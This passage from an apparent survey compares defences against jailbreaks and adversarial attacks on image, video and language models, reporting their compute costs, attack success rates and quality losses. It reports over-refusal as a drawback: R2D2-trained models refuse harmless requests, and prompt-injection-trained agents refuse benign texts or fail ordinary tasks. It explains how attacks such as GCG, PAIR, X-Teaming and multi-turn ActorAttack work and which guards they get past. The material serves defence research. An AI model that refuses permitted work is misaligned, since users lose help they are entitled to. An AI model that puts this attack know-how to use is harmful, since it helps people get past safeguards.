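Security is much more closely related to picture quality. The rank correlation between FID and ASR over the nine methods is −0.78, so the methods that stopped more attacks also tended to change ordinary pictures more. FID here seems to measure distance from the undefended model's own pictures, since SPM's 5.5 is far below the 16.7 that Zhang and colleagues measured for the undefended model. SPM barely alters the model, which lowers its FID and would also explain why it stops so few attacks. All four methods with an ASR below 5% have an FID of about 14, and the other five have lower FIDs. On this evidence, the main drawback of stronger security is lower fidelity to the original model.

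The differences at the top of the ranking are too small to matter, since they could be due to chance. The published percentages are consistent with test sets of 1,000 MMA prompts, 107 Ring-A-Bell prompts and 272 P4D prompts. With those set sizes, TEA failed on 18 of 1,379 prompts, DES on 19 and AdvUnlearn on 25. On P4D, AdvUnlearn did better than TEA, failing on 3 prompts while TEA failed on 6.

Training the text encoder does not by itself ensure a low ASR. Safe-CLIP, which also fine-tunes the text encoder, had an average ASR of 56% in the same tests. SalUn, which trains the denoising network, reached 4%, but its FID was 36. The cost table gives no training time for either method, so they are not among the nine.

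Farashah and colleagues developed TEA, and developers tend to tune their own method more carefully than its rivals. Their main comparison also used Stable Diffusion v1.4, which dates from 2022. In a smaller comparison on Stable Diffusion 3.5, which is newer and larger, the average ASR was 42.8% with no defence, 25.1% with SAFREE, 24.9% with DES and 7.5% with TEA. SAFREE stopped about 40% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded on both models. DES stopped 99% on v1.4 but only 42% on 3.5, so a defence that looks nearly perfect on v1.4 may be mediocre on other models. But when Ahn and Jung, who developed DES, applied it to FLUX.1, the average ASR over four sets of prompts fell from 56% to 9%. DES may suit some newer models better than others, or it may work better when its developers apply it.

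### Other tests, other rankings

The table in the paper on DES must share data with the nine-method table, so it isn't an independent check. The Ring-A-Bell and P4D figures are identical to the last decimal for all nine older defences that appear in both papers, although Ahn and Jung name v1.5 as their model and Farashah and colleagues name v1.4. The MMA figures agree for some methods and differ widely for others. ESD, for example, has an ASR of 8.5% in one table and 45.6% in the other.

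The results in *SAFREE* are more informative because they cover the same three attack collections and start from almost the same baseline. The averages below are calculated from its figures for each collection.

| Method | Average ASR in *SAFREE* | Average ASR in Farashah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 92.5% | 92.6% |
| SLD (strong) | 80.0% | 82.3% |
| ESD | 71.7% | 32.6% |
| UCE | 62.2% | 43.4% |
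| SAFREE | 36.1% | 55.6% |

The two papers rank ESD, UCE and SAFREE in opposite orders. SAFREE, which slows down every image, is the best of the three in its own paper and the worst in the later one. The results differ most for SAFREE on Ring-A-Bell, at 11.4% and 76.6% respectively. Differences in the prompts chosen from each collection, the detector's threshold and the version of each method could all contribute. The SAFREE team and Farashah and colleagues each had an interest in their own method, so a comparison by independent researchers deserves more weight.

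Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 13 methods or settings on Stable Diffusion v1.4 in *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. They measured the share of unsafe pictures, covering nudity, violence and horror, that each defence removed, so higher is safer. For the adversarial test, they generated about 500 Ring-A-Bell prompts and made 10 pictures from each. The table shows results for ten of the 13 methods or settings.

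| Method | Training time | Unsafe pictures removed, ordinary prompts | Unsafe pictures removed, Ring-A-Bell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative prompt | 0 | 71.7% | 34.3% |
| SLD (medium) | 0 | 58.4% | 32.0% |
| SLD (strong) | 0 | 80.2% | 73.6% |
| SLD (maximum) | 0 | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| MACE | 1 min | 33.5% | 85.0% |
| UCE | 2 min | 26.1% | 45.6% |
| ESD | 7 min | 5.4% | 24.4% |
| SalUn | 8 min | 64.0% | 55.9% |
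| SPM | 2.6 h | 5.5% | 5.8% |
| AdvUnlearn | 10.1 h | 70.6% | 94.0% |

AdvUnlearn does well here too, but SLD at its maximum setting does slightly better with no training. The rank correlation between training time and the share removed under attack is −0.30 across all 13 rows and −0.03 across the nine that involve training or editing. This comparison, which uses a different set of methods, another judge and other hardware, again shows no benefit from longer training.

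The three SLD settings are the most useful for separating security from compute, because they use the same number of predictions per image but remove between 32% and 96% of unsafe pictures under attack. Stronger protection reduced image quality. FID on ordinary captions rose from 24.0 at the medium setting to 33.4 at the maximum, compared with 17.8 for ESD. MACE, which combines a closed-form edit with small trained modules, was fast and resisted most attacks, but its FID of 51.2 was the worst that Chen and colleagues report.

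ESD's low scores partly reflect the test setup. For the results on ordinary prompts, each method had to remove 14 concepts at once, from "nudity" to "distorted face". When trained on nudity alone, ESD removed between 62% and 85% of the nude pictures, depending on the prompts and the list of keywords. ESD also comes in two versions that train different layers of the denoising network. On the nudity prompts from Ring-A-Bell, one removed 44% of unsafe pictures and the other 11%. Differences this large can reverse the ranking of two methods when a competitor chooses the settings.

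Chen and colleagues also tested the approach that takes the most compute, filtering the training data and retraining from scratch. Stable Diffusion v2.1, whose developers did this, produced only 2% fewer unsafe pictures overall than v1.4 across four collections of prompts, and it produced more on three of the four. The two versions differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of filtering. But it shows that a defence can take far more compute than AdvUnlearn and leave the amount of unsafe output almost unchanged.

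*T2I-RiskyPrompt*, a second outside benchmark, covers more kinds of harm but gives no costs. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues collected 6,432 prompts in 14 categories, all plainly worded requests rather than optimised attacks, and checked by hand that each one led to a risky picture. In their tests, they made two pictures per prompt and counted the prompt as successful if either was risky. The table shows seven of the nine defences they tested on Stable Diffusion v1.4.

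| Method | Pornography | Violence | Disturbing content | Illegal activities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 97.6% | 74.2% | 85.2% | 73.7% |
| Negative prompt | 85.9% | 24.5% | 48.6% | 39.4% |
| SLD | 87.4% | 17.9% | 39.1% | 32.2% |
| SAFREE | 87.9% | 23.2% | 47.0% | 34.1% |
| UCE | 61.8% | 37.5% | 73.0% | 43.9% |
| RECE | 39.9% | 20.0% | 51.3% | 29.4% |
| MACE | 19.0% | 1.1% | 9.6% | 15.3% |
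| TRCE | 3.2% | 11.4% | 29.9% | 40.1% |

The three guidance methods hardly reduced pornography but worked better than UCE in every other category. Most comparisons of image defences, including the nine-method table, test only nudity, where guidance works worst. SAFREE may make each image take 50% longer to generate, but it did only about as well as the plain negative prompt, with a gain of no more than about 5 percentage points in any of the four categories.

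Fine-tuned methods did best in every column. TRCE, which trains the model to suppress a concept in both the text and the image, also had the lowest FID of the nine defences, at 12.1. Its results on pornography are an exception to the pattern that more secure defences reduce image quality. However, it was weaker than SLD and SAFREE on illegal activities. RECE, a closed-form edit that takes seconds, did better than UCE in all four categories.

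*T2I-RiskyPrompt* also tests filters. The undefended model produced a risky picture for 79% of prompts on average over the 14 categories. A list of forbidden words reduced this to 12%, a text classifier to 17%, and two image classifiers to 51% and 66%. All four together reduced it to 9%. The word list takes by far the least compute to run, but the researchers wrote it for the benchmark's own categories, which gave it an advantage it would not have in real use. It let many risky pictures through on MMA prompts, which replace risky words with invented strings.

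### Adding guidance to an unlearned model

The formulas for training-based defences and guidance suggest that guidance written in words will often help an unlearned model very little and may do harm, even though the two methods work at different points.

SLD steers away from a forbidden concept, here nudity, by subtracting μ × (prediction with unsafe words − prediction without prompt). This works only if the unsafe words still move the model's prediction towards nudity. ESD trains the model to make the difference −η times its original value. If ESD succeeds and the unprompted prediction stays the same, applying SLD to the ESD-trained model adds μη times the original difference, which pushes the picture towards nudity.

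Other methods cancel SLD's effect without reversing it. DES moves the word "nudity" to the embedding of an empty prompt, and UCE can do much the same in the layers it edits. The difference between the two prompts is then close to zero, so SLD slows down every image without making it safer. TEA makes forbidden prompts resemble prompts about clothed people, so guidance could push images away from harmless content. SAFREE has a related problem on a retrained text encoder, because it builds its toxic subspace from embeddings that may no longer represent toxic concepts.

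The remedy is to steer away from an embedding that still produces the concept in the unlearned model, instead of from the concept's name. The CCE attack, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, finds such an embedding by learning one for an invented word from several pictures of the erased concept. A defender can run the same search and use the result as the negative input. CCE embeddings brought nudity back in 39% of tests even against AdvUnlearn. The developer has to run the search once and repeat it whenever the weights change, and SLD still slows the generation of each image. How much security the combination adds depends on whether steering away from one embedding also blocks attacks that recover the concept in other ways.

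A developer can also avoid the conflict by training the second defence on a model that already has the first, as a recent method for video does.

### Video

Like image generators, video generators start from noise and a prompt, so some image defences also apply to them. *SAFREE* includes tests on two video generators. On CogVideoX-5B, the share of prompts that produced unsafe video fell from 76% to 30% for sexual prompts and from 80% to 59% for violent ones. On the older ZeroScope, it fell from 52% to 18% and from 72% to 51%, respectively.

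Video also gives a defence more chances to fail, because a forbidden object can be absent from most of a clip and reappear in a few frames. Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *FADE*, measure this with

reactivation gap = highest score in any frame − average score over all frames

where the score is a detector's confidence that the concept is present. A low average can hide a clip that is unsafe for half a second.

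FADE (Frame-Aware Diffusion Erasure) starts with a closed-form edit similar to UCE, which takes about a minute but on its own leaves the forbidden concepts largely visible. It then trains a small adapter for each concept on the edited model, using a loss similar to ESD's and an extra term that penalises only the frames where most of the concept leaks through. Each adapter's strength depends on the frame and the denoising step. For each prompt, FADE compares the text with every erased concept and switches on the matching adapters. Li and colleagues found that adapters trained on the edited model left less of the concept behind, and did less damage, than adapters trained on the original model.

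Sixteen concepts were removed at once from Wan2.1, an open-weight video generator with 1.3 billion parameters. The table shows how often a classifier still recognised nine of the erased objects. Fréchet Video Distance (FVD) is the video counterpart of FID, and lower scores are better.

| Method | Kind | Erased objects still recognised | FVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | 77.8% | 147 |
| T2VUnlearning | fine-tuning | 65.7% | 216 |
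| Refusal vector | closed-form edit | 60.1% | 185 |
| SAFREE | inference-time | 52.6% | 213 |
| VideoEraser | inference-time | 15.5% | 203 |
| FADE | edit and trained adapters | 4.9% | 159 |

VideoEraser, which adjusts the prompt's embedding and the guidance for each clip, beat both earlier methods that change the weights. The kind of defence predicts the result no better for video than for images. The test also favours FADE, which Li and colleagues designed to remove many concepts at once, while earlier studies of the other methods removed one concept or category at a time.

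These figures come from ordinary prompts. Li and colleagues report that FADE also had the lowest ASR of the methods they compared on four collections of jailbreak prompts. FADE needs more one-time training as the number of concepts grows, because each needs its own adapter, though a developer can train the adapters in parallel. The extra computation at inference depends on the prompt. Most harmless prompts activate no adapters, but a prompt that names several erased concepts activates several.

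## Published comparisons for language models

Attacks on language models take more compute to find than attacks on image models. AdvUnlearn's search can adjust an embedding in small steps, but someone attacking a chatbot has to send tokens, which are discrete. A search over text therefore has to swap whole tokens and test whether each swap helped. Adversarial training repeats this search throughout training, so early versions for language models were very slow.

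### Training against attacks written as text

The standard search method is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). It adds a string of tokens to the end of a harmful request and changes them to reduce

loss = −log(probability that the model gives a chosen harmful answer)

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible strings of 20 tokens. GCG uses gradients to pick promising token swaps, but it still has to run the model on the candidates to find the best one. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) reports that one attack takes hundreds of thousands of model evaluations. *HarmBench* (2024), a widely used test of attacks and refusals, reports a time of 20 minutes on an Nvidia A100 for one prompt against a 7-billion-parameter model.

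*HarmBench* also introduced R2D2, the first adversarial training method to make a language model clearly more robust to a range of attacks. R2D2 saves compute by keeping a pool of 180 attack prompts and improving them as training goes on, instead of starting each search afresh. At each of 500 training steps, it takes 8 prompts from the pool, runs 5 GCG steps on each against the current model, and then changes the weights to reduce

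−log(1 − probability of the harmful answer) − log(probability of a refusal) + ordinary training loss on harmless conversations

The last term keeps the model useful. Every 50 steps, R2D2 replaces a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied. The run took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 processor-hours. A fresh 20-minute search for each of the 4,000 prompts used in training would have taken about 1,330 processor-hours.

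GCG attacks succeeded 5.9% of the time against the R2D2 model, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat. The R2D2 model improved less against attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewriting the request in ordinary English until the target complies. Averaged over all attacks, the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 Chat were harder to break than the R2D2 model. Attack success did not fall with model size within the six families that *HarmBench* compared, whose models ranged from 7 to 70 billion parameters, although larger models use more compute for every answer.

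### Training against perturbed embeddings and activations

Xhonneux and colleagues avoided the search over text by attacking the embeddings directly. Their method, CAT, adds a small shift δ to each token's embedding and updates it with

new δ = δ + step size × sign(gradient of the log probability of the harmful answer)

The shift can't exceed a fixed limit of between 5% and 10% of the average embedding size. Each update adjusts every token at once, without comparing candidates, so 10 updates are enough. The shifted embeddings usually match no real text, so users couldn't type them, but the model still learns to refuse them.

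Xhonneux and colleagues measured compute by counting passes through the model. They found that one R2D2 attack took 128.5 times as much compute as one of their own, and that R2D2's whole training run took 299 times as much as theirs. If running time is proportional to compute, their training run would take about 26 processor-minutes, compared with 128 processor-hours for R2D2.

The saving is useful only if resistance to inputs that don't correspond to any real text carries over to real prompts. In tests, CAT did make models more robust to GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN, which evolves readable jailbreaks with a genetic algorithm. The tests used only 40 harmful requests because attacking a model with real text takes a lot of compute. Even if none of 40 attacks succeeds, the true success rate could be as high as 7%.

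Latent adversarial training applies the same idea to the activations in a hidden layer. The attack still takes most of the compute, about two-thirds in the 8-step set-up studied by He, Lin and colleagues (2026) in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*. They ran the attack on a copy of the model with a quarter of the neurons in certain layers removed, which cut the compute per training step by about 20%. Training a tiny added module instead of all the weights brought the average saving to 29.6%, with some loss of robustness. They tested only models that classify text, so the figures may differ for chatbots.

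Training a model with circuit breakers doesn't require a search for attacks. The developer trains the model so that its activations on harmful text no longer resemble the original model's, while its activations on harmless text stay the same. If a jailbreak leads the model towards a harmful answer, the altered activations make it stop or produce nonsense. The training targets the harmful answer rather than the wording of the request, so it doesn't need an example of every jailbreak. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) lists circuit breakers among defences that act during inference, but the method uses extra compute in training and the finished model runs at its normal speed.

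Closed-form edits also exist for language models. *EVA* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) treats one matrix in a layer as a lookup table that turns an activation pattern into an output. It collects the patterns that harmful words such as "hack" produce, and finds an output that leads to a refusal without changing harmless answers much. It then solves for a matrix that links the patterns to that output. EVA takes 24 minutes, while UCE takes seconds, probably because EVA needs a separate optimisation to find the right output.

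### Checks and corrections while the model answers

Guard models are safety classifiers, often language models themselves, that check the request, the answer or both. A guard that checks requests can stop a harmful one before the main model uses any compute on it. Checking answers adds more delay because the guard has to wait for them, but it gives the guard more information.

SafeDecoding instead changes how the model picks its words. The developer trains a second version of the model, called the expert, to refuse harmful requests. For the first few tokens of each answer, the system uses

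new probability = original probability + α × (expert's probability − original probability)

This has the same form as the guidance formula for images. The correction covers only the first few tokens because a model that starts by refusing will usually continue to refuse. Running two models for those tokens adds little time to a long answer.

A safety prompt is an instruction added to the user's request. In *Defend LLMs Through Self-Consciousness*, Huang and Nonato de Paula (2025) told models to answer the question, score the answer's harmfulness from 0 to 10, and refuse if the score was above 0. In a longer version, models had to write five answers and refuse if any scored above 0. On 720 prompts that use a mixture of attack techniques, the average attack success rate (ASR) over seven models was 70% without a safety prompt, 22% with the one-answer version and 17% with the five-answer version.

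Writing five answers generally took longer but made some models less safe. The attack success rate rose from 20% to 34% for Zephyr on one set of prompts and from 3% to 12% for Baichuan on another. Huang and Nonato de Paula didn't test harmless requests, so some of the safety gain could come from models refusing too much.

### Training time and attack success

Wang, Qiu and colleagues timed five defences for Vicuna-7B, an older open-weight chatbot, on one Nvidia A40 GPU. The attack success rate (ASR) is an average over GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR attacks on four sets of harmful requests. MT-Bench scores the quality of ordinary conversation out of 10.

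| Method | Training time | Latency multiplier | Average ASR | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | 1 | 82.1% | 6.8 |
| EVA | 0.4 h | 1 | 6.7% | 6.8 |
| SafeDecoding | 0.6 h | 1.07 | 10.7% | 6.6 |
| Circuit breakers | 1.0 h | 1 | 7.3% | 5.3 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 1.5 h | 1 | 23.2% | 5.6 |
| LED | 6.2 h | 1 | 8.8% | 3.7 |

LoRA fine-tuning trains small added matrices to produce refusals, and LED retrains only the layers most involved in safety. LED took about 15 times as long to train as EVA, let slightly more attacks through and degraded ordinary conversation the most. Across the five methods, longer training tended to go with a higher attack success rate (rank correlation +0.5), but five methods are too few to establish a trend.

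SafeDecoding takes 0.4 hours less to train than circuit breakers but slows every answer by 7%, which would cancel out the time saved after about six hours of generating answers. Circuit breakers also stopped more attacks, but their MT-Bench score suggests that users would notice the difference in ordinary conversation.

The same researchers tested InternVL3.5-8B, a model that accepts images as well as text. JailGuard, which alters each input in several ways and compares the model's answers, made the model take 8 times as long. The average attack success rate in the detailed results was about 18% without a defence and 13% with JailGuard. EVA reduced it to 0.9% without slowing the model, and VLGuard, a fine-tuning method, reduced it to 1.8%.

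*AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison on five newer and older models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. Its method leaves the original weights unchanged and adjusts attention heads, the parts of each layer that carry information between tokens. It selects a fifth of the heads and strengthens or weakens their output by an amount that depends on the prompt. It does this only while the model processes the prompt, so it adds little time.

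Each defence was trained on 30 examples, then tested on 2,115 harmful prompts from nine kinds of attack and on 500 harmless requests. The table gives averages over the five models. Some of these averages were calculated from the results for each model.

| Method | Training time | Attacks not refused | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | 28.8% | 99.1% |
| DDPO | 37 s | 4.0% | 91.2% |
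| AttentionSwitch | 63 s | 3.4% | 97.7% |
| ASGuard | 75 s | 20.5% | 97.8% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 107 s | 4.4% | 67.6% |
| Full fine-tuning | 153 s | 3.9% | 24.6% |

Full fine-tuning took the longest and looks nearly as secure as AttentionSwitch, but it reduced four of the five models to about 24% on MMLU, a general knowledge test with four options per question. Guessing would achieve the same score. Thirty examples are very few for changing every weight in a model, so this result is weak evidence about fine-tuning with plenty of data.

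Training on 120 examples took four to five times as long for most methods but did not reliably improve security. The share of attacks missed fell from 3.4% to 1.0% with AttentionSwitch, but rose from 4.4% to 12.0% with LoRA fine-tuning.

An answer took 197 milliseconds on average without a defence, 202 with AttentionSwitch or ASGuard, and 227 with DDPO, which adds a trained vector to the input of one layer. DDPO takes 26 seconds less to train than AttentionSwitch, but its extra time per answer cancels out that difference after about 1,000 answers.

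EVA and AttentionSwitch each did best in their own developers' tests, which mostly used static attacks. Both were also tested against adaptive attacks, which raised EVA's average ASR from 6.8% to 11.2% on Vicuna and from 1.2% to 11.3% on Qwen2.5-7B. Wang, Qiu and colleagues did not run these attacks on the methods they compared with EVA, so their ranking may not hold against an attacker who adapts. Obidov and colleagues ran adaptive attacks, using GCG and PAIR, on both AttentionSwitch and its rivals. Every defence did worse, but the ranking stayed the same. AttentionSwitch failed to refuse 15% of the attacks, DDPO 21% and ASGuard 34%.

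### Guard models that were slow without being safer

Wang, Ji and colleagues compared 13 guard settings on Llama 3 8B Instruct, using nine kinds of attack. They scored delay, memory use and false alarms from 0 for the worst guard to 1 for the best. The table shows nine of the settings. "Input" means the guard reads only the request, and "output" means it also reads the answer.

| Guard | Average ASR | Speed score | Memory score | False-alarm score |
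|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 23.7% | – | – | – |
| GuardReasoner (input) | 13.5% | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.56 |
| GuardReasoner (output) | 14.1% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.91 |
| WildGuard (input) | 14.3% | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| GradientCuff | 14.8% | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| SelfDefend (intent) | 15.0% | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| WildGuard (output) | 15.8% | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.91 |
| Prompt Guard | 16.3% | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
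| Llama Guard (output) | 22.5% | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| SmoothLLM | 30.3% | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.49 |

Slower guards tended to be safer here. The rank correlation between delay and ASR over all 13 settings is −0.55, just short of significance at the 5% level. But GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, was the slowest guard in both positions, and its lowest ASR was only 0.8 percentage points below that of the much faster input version of WildGuard. Six of the nine attacks used just 100 harmful requests each, so a difference this small could be due to chance.

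GradientCuff was nearly as slow as GuardReasoner. It runs the main model repeatedly to test how slight changes to the prompt affect the model's tendency to refuse. SelfDefend had about the same average attack success rate (ASR) but adds almost no delay. It runs a second model alongside the main one to identify the user's intent.

SmoothLLM, which tries several randomly altered copies of the prompt, added some delay and had a higher average attack success rate (ASR) than no guard. The increase came from one attack, ActorAttack, which spreads a harmful request over a conversation. It succeeded 89% of the time with SmoothLLM and 23% without it. SmoothLLM made almost no difference to the average ASR of the other eight attacks.

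Most guards did little against the strongest attack, X-Teaming, which is not apparent from the averages. X-Teaming uses several cooperating models to plan a conversation and adapts to the target's replies. It succeeded in 91% of cases without a guard, and in 92% and 95% with the two versions of GuardReasoner. GradientCuff reduced the success rate to 64%, the lowest for any guard, so its delay did bring some protection against this attack.

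Llama 3's own training also makes the guards look more effective than they are. Prompt Guard, a classifier with 86 million parameters, let through 60% of the attack prompts, but the attack success rate was only 16% because the main model refused many of the prompts that got through. With a less cautious model, a guard with the same miss rate would allow many more attacks to succeed.

The most recent comparison covers agents that control robots or act in simulated environments. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tested six guards against five attacks on two such systems and found a consistent trade-off between security, usability and efficiency. A guard's overhead depended largely on how it reached its decisions, which fits the long delays of GuardReasoner and GradientCuff.

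### Over-refusal

R2D2 took 128 processor-hours to train, but its main drawback was that the model refused harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues wrote 40 such requests, including "Tell me a story", in the same grammatical style as the harmful requests used for training. The R2D2 model often refused them, apparently because it had learned to react to the style. CAT refused far fewer. Earlier tests missed R2D2's problem because they applied the usual chat format when measuring safety but not when measuring usefulness, whereas a real chatbot uses the same format for every request.

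Guard models also block harmless requests, to differing degrees. One version of SelfDefend blocked 22% of the prompts that Wang, Ji and colleagues sampled from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that sound harmful. WildGuard blocked more than 10% when it read only the request, but less than 5% when it also read the answer. A developer can therefore reduce false alarms by accepting more delay, which is a better reason to use a slower check than the small differences in attack success rate.

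Safety prompts can make answers worse even when the model doesn't refuse. AdaShield, which adds a tailored safety prompt, made InternVL3.5-8B only 5% slower and cut its average attack success rate from 18% to 3%. But the model's score on MM-Vet v2, a test of general ability with images, fell from 69 to 46 with AdaShield, while EVA left it unchanged.

### Agents that stop working after defence training

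An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as email or a banking system. In prompt injection, attackers hide instructions in the material an agent reads. Defence training teaches the model to ignore such instructions. Li and Zhao (2026), in *The Autonomy Tax*, found that this training can also leave the agent unable to complete its tasks.

The agents had 97 ordinary tasks and a limit of 10 steps. Some tool results contained phrases that resembled an attack, but no attack took place. StruQ trains the model on inputs in which markers separate instructions from data, while SecAlign trains it to prefer answers that ignore injected instructions. The last column is calculated from the published figures and includes the steps spent on failed tasks.

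| Model | Defence | Tasks completed | Average steps per task | Steps per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | none | 86.6% | 5.3 | 6 |
| Llama 3 8B | StruQ | 80.4% | 5.4 | 7 |
| Llama 3 8B | SecAlign | 63.9% | 7.8 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta SecAlign | 85.6% | 5.5 | 6 |
| Mistral 7B | none | 50.5% | 6.1 | 12 |
| Mistral 7B | StruQ | 14.4% | 8.7 | 60 |
| Mistral 7B | SecAlign | 1.0% | 9.9 | 964 |

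The number of steps an agent takes affects how much compute it uses as well as how useful it is. A training-based defence should add no compute to a single request, but an agent that refuses or makes a malformed tool call tries again, and every retry uses more compute. SecAlign doubled the number of steps per completed task on Llama 3. On Mistral, the agent completed only one task out of 97 with SecAlign.

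Many failures came at the first step, before the agent had read any tool results, so the suspicious phrases could not have caused them. Models defended with StruQ or SecAlign failed to produce a valid first action in 46% to 77% of tasks, compared with 2% to 3% for the undefended models. Agents could sometimes recover from a failed first step, however. Llama 3 with StruQ failed at the first step in 77% of tasks but still completed 80% of them.

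Li and Zhao also tested the models on 289 difficult attack prompts and 61 harmless technical texts. Undefended Llama 3 refused 83% of the attacks and none of the harmless texts. With StruQ, it refused 37% of the attacks and 70% of the harmless texts. With SecAlign, it refused 27% of the attacks and 25% of the harmless texts. Li and Zhao attribute these results to training that teaches the model to respond to suspicious words instead of to the threat itself.

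The attack test is partly unfair to these defences. Some prompts are disguised requests from the user, such as for help with a novel about hacking, whereas StruQ and SecAlign are meant to stop instructions hidden in data. A model can also resist a hidden instruction by ignoring it and continuing with the task, which would not count as a refusal. But neither point explains why the models refused far fewer attacks than before, or why they could no longer use their tools.

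Meta SecAlign, Meta's own version of the method, is the best evidence that defence training need not do this much harm. Its task completion rate was only 1 percentage point below that of undefended Llama 3, and it refused almost no harmless texts. The task comparison is imperfect because Meta SecAlign is built on Llama 3.1, and the table has no task results for undefended Llama 3.1. Meta's training still weakened some of the refusals the model already had. Li and Zhao did test undefended Llama 3.1 on attack prompts, and it refused 80% of them, compared with 68% for Meta SecAlign.

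## Experiments that vary the compute spent on training

AdvUnlearn and TEA differ in their losses, training data and tuning as well as in training time, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of compute. An experiment that keeps one method and varies only the amount of training is more informative.

### Attack steps in AdvUnlearn

Zhang and colleagues trained AdvUnlearn with either a 30-step or a one-step attack search. The standard 30-step version takes about 22 hours to train and had an attack success rate of 21.13% under UnlearnDiffAtk. The one-step version takes about 3.4 hours, at 12.13 seconds per iteration, and had a rate of 28.87%. The longer training therefore lowered the attack success rate by 7.7 percentage points. By the earlier formula for repeated attempts, an attacker who wants a 95% chance of success would need 13 attempts instead of 9.

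Even this small gain is uncertain. The published percentages fit a test set of 142 prompts, with 30 successful attacks against the 30-step model and 41 against the one-step model. If the two results are independent, the difference is about 1.5 standard errors, so it could be due to chance. The experiment also didn't test any number of steps between 1 and 30, so it can't show whether 5 steps would do as well as 30.

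Several other choices made a larger difference to the ASR. Each row of the table shows the standard version of AdvUnlearn with one change, and only the change in attack steps should affect the training time much.

| Change to the standard version | ASR | FID |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.1% | 19.3 |
| One attack step instead of 30 | 28.9% | 19.9 |
| Attack token combined with the forbidden prompt in two other ways | 36.6% and 45.1% | 19.4 and 19.6 |
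| No filter to remove captions related to nudity from the retain set | 38.0% | 18.9 |
| Captions based on a different image collection | 45.1% | 19.1 |
| Denoising network trained instead of the text encoder | 64.8% | 19.9 |

Training the text encoder instead of the denoising network lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by 44 points, nearly six times the reduction from the 29 extra attack steps. Plain ESD on the text encoder, without any search, gave an even lower ASR but ruined ordinary pictures.

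The weight on the retain term, which keeps harmless prompts working, also matters more than the number of attack steps. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 0.7, the ASR rose from 13% to 37% and the CLIP score improved from 0.282 to 0.300. Some of the other differences in the table probably reflect the same trade-off, because the alternative captions and token placements also gave slightly higher CLIP scores than the standard version. A developer might match the 30-step version's ASR by using one attack step and a lower weight, with some loss of image quality, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test that combination.

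### Adversarial training in language models

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, varied both the amount of adversarial training and the size of the model. They mostly tested classifiers that choose between two labels, such as whether an email is spam, because this makes it clear whether an attack has worked. They built the classifiers from two families of open-weight language models, Pythia and Qwen2.5. The adversarially trained versions ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters for Pythia and from 0.5 to 7 billion for Qwen2.5. The main attack used GCG to find ten tokens that would turn a correct label into a wrong one when added to the end of the text.

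In each round of training, Howe and colleagues attacked the current model on 200 examples, added the results to a growing pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and clean data. Five rounds reduced the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20% on several tasks, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on ordinary examples usually stayed the same or improved. These classifiers avoided the damage that adversarial training did to R2D2, but they only choose between two labels, and a chatbot's answers can get worse in many more ways.

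The first part of this gain takes very little compute. On the spam task, an attack that used 0.0001% of Pythia's pretraining compute on each example succeeded about half the time before adversarial training and less than 10% of the time afterwards. The adversarial training used 0.001% of the pretraining compute, as much as attacking ten examples.

Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach the same attack success rate (ASR), but they needed more compute in total because each round took more. Without adversarial training, a larger model wasn't reliably safer. When the task was to judge whether film reviews were positive, the ASR was almost 100% for the smallest Pythia model and below 20% for the largest. But on the spam task, attacks succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million.

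The evidence on size is also mixed for chatbots. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) tested Qwen2.5 chat models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and found no consistent benefit from size alone. But Howe and colleagues found that larger models in the same family resisted harmful requests better, which they attribute to the models' earlier safety training. The two studies used different sets of requests, which may explain the disagreement.

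Attackers also do better with more compute. If ρ is the ASR and κ is the compute spent on an attack, Howe and colleagues describe the relationship by fitting

log(ρ / (1 − ρ)) = a × log κ + b

When ρ is small, it is roughly proportional to κ raised to the power a. Attacks on both undefended and adversarially trained models improved smoothly, so a low attack success rate at one budget doesn't mean that an attack with a larger budget would fail.

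To compare attackers with defenders, they estimated how much compute an attack on the spam task needs to reach a 2% success rate after different amounts of adversarial training. If D is the training compute and A is the attack compute, the results approximately follow

A = c × D^s

where c and s are constants for a given model. The exponent s was below 1 for every model size, so doubling the training compute less than doubled the compute an attacker needed. If s were 0.5, for example, four times as much training would only double the attacker's cost. An attacker and a defender who both double their compute therefore end up with a higher ASR than before.

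The training can still be worthwhile when s is below 1, because the developer spends D only once, while every attacker who works alone has to spend A. Larger models also shifted the balance towards the defender. Howe and colleagues suggest that attacks could eventually require more compute than defence if that trend continued, but this extrapolates beyond the models they tested.

The calculation also assumes that the attacker uses the kind of attack the developer trained against. Models trained on GCG attacks became more robust to BEAST, a weaker attack that builds its added text one token at a time. When the attack tokens were near, but not at, the end of the text, large models kept most of their protection and small ones kept less. When the tokens came at the start, no model was reliably protected. More training rounds with tokens at the end would improve results on the original test but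 leave this weakness largely in place.

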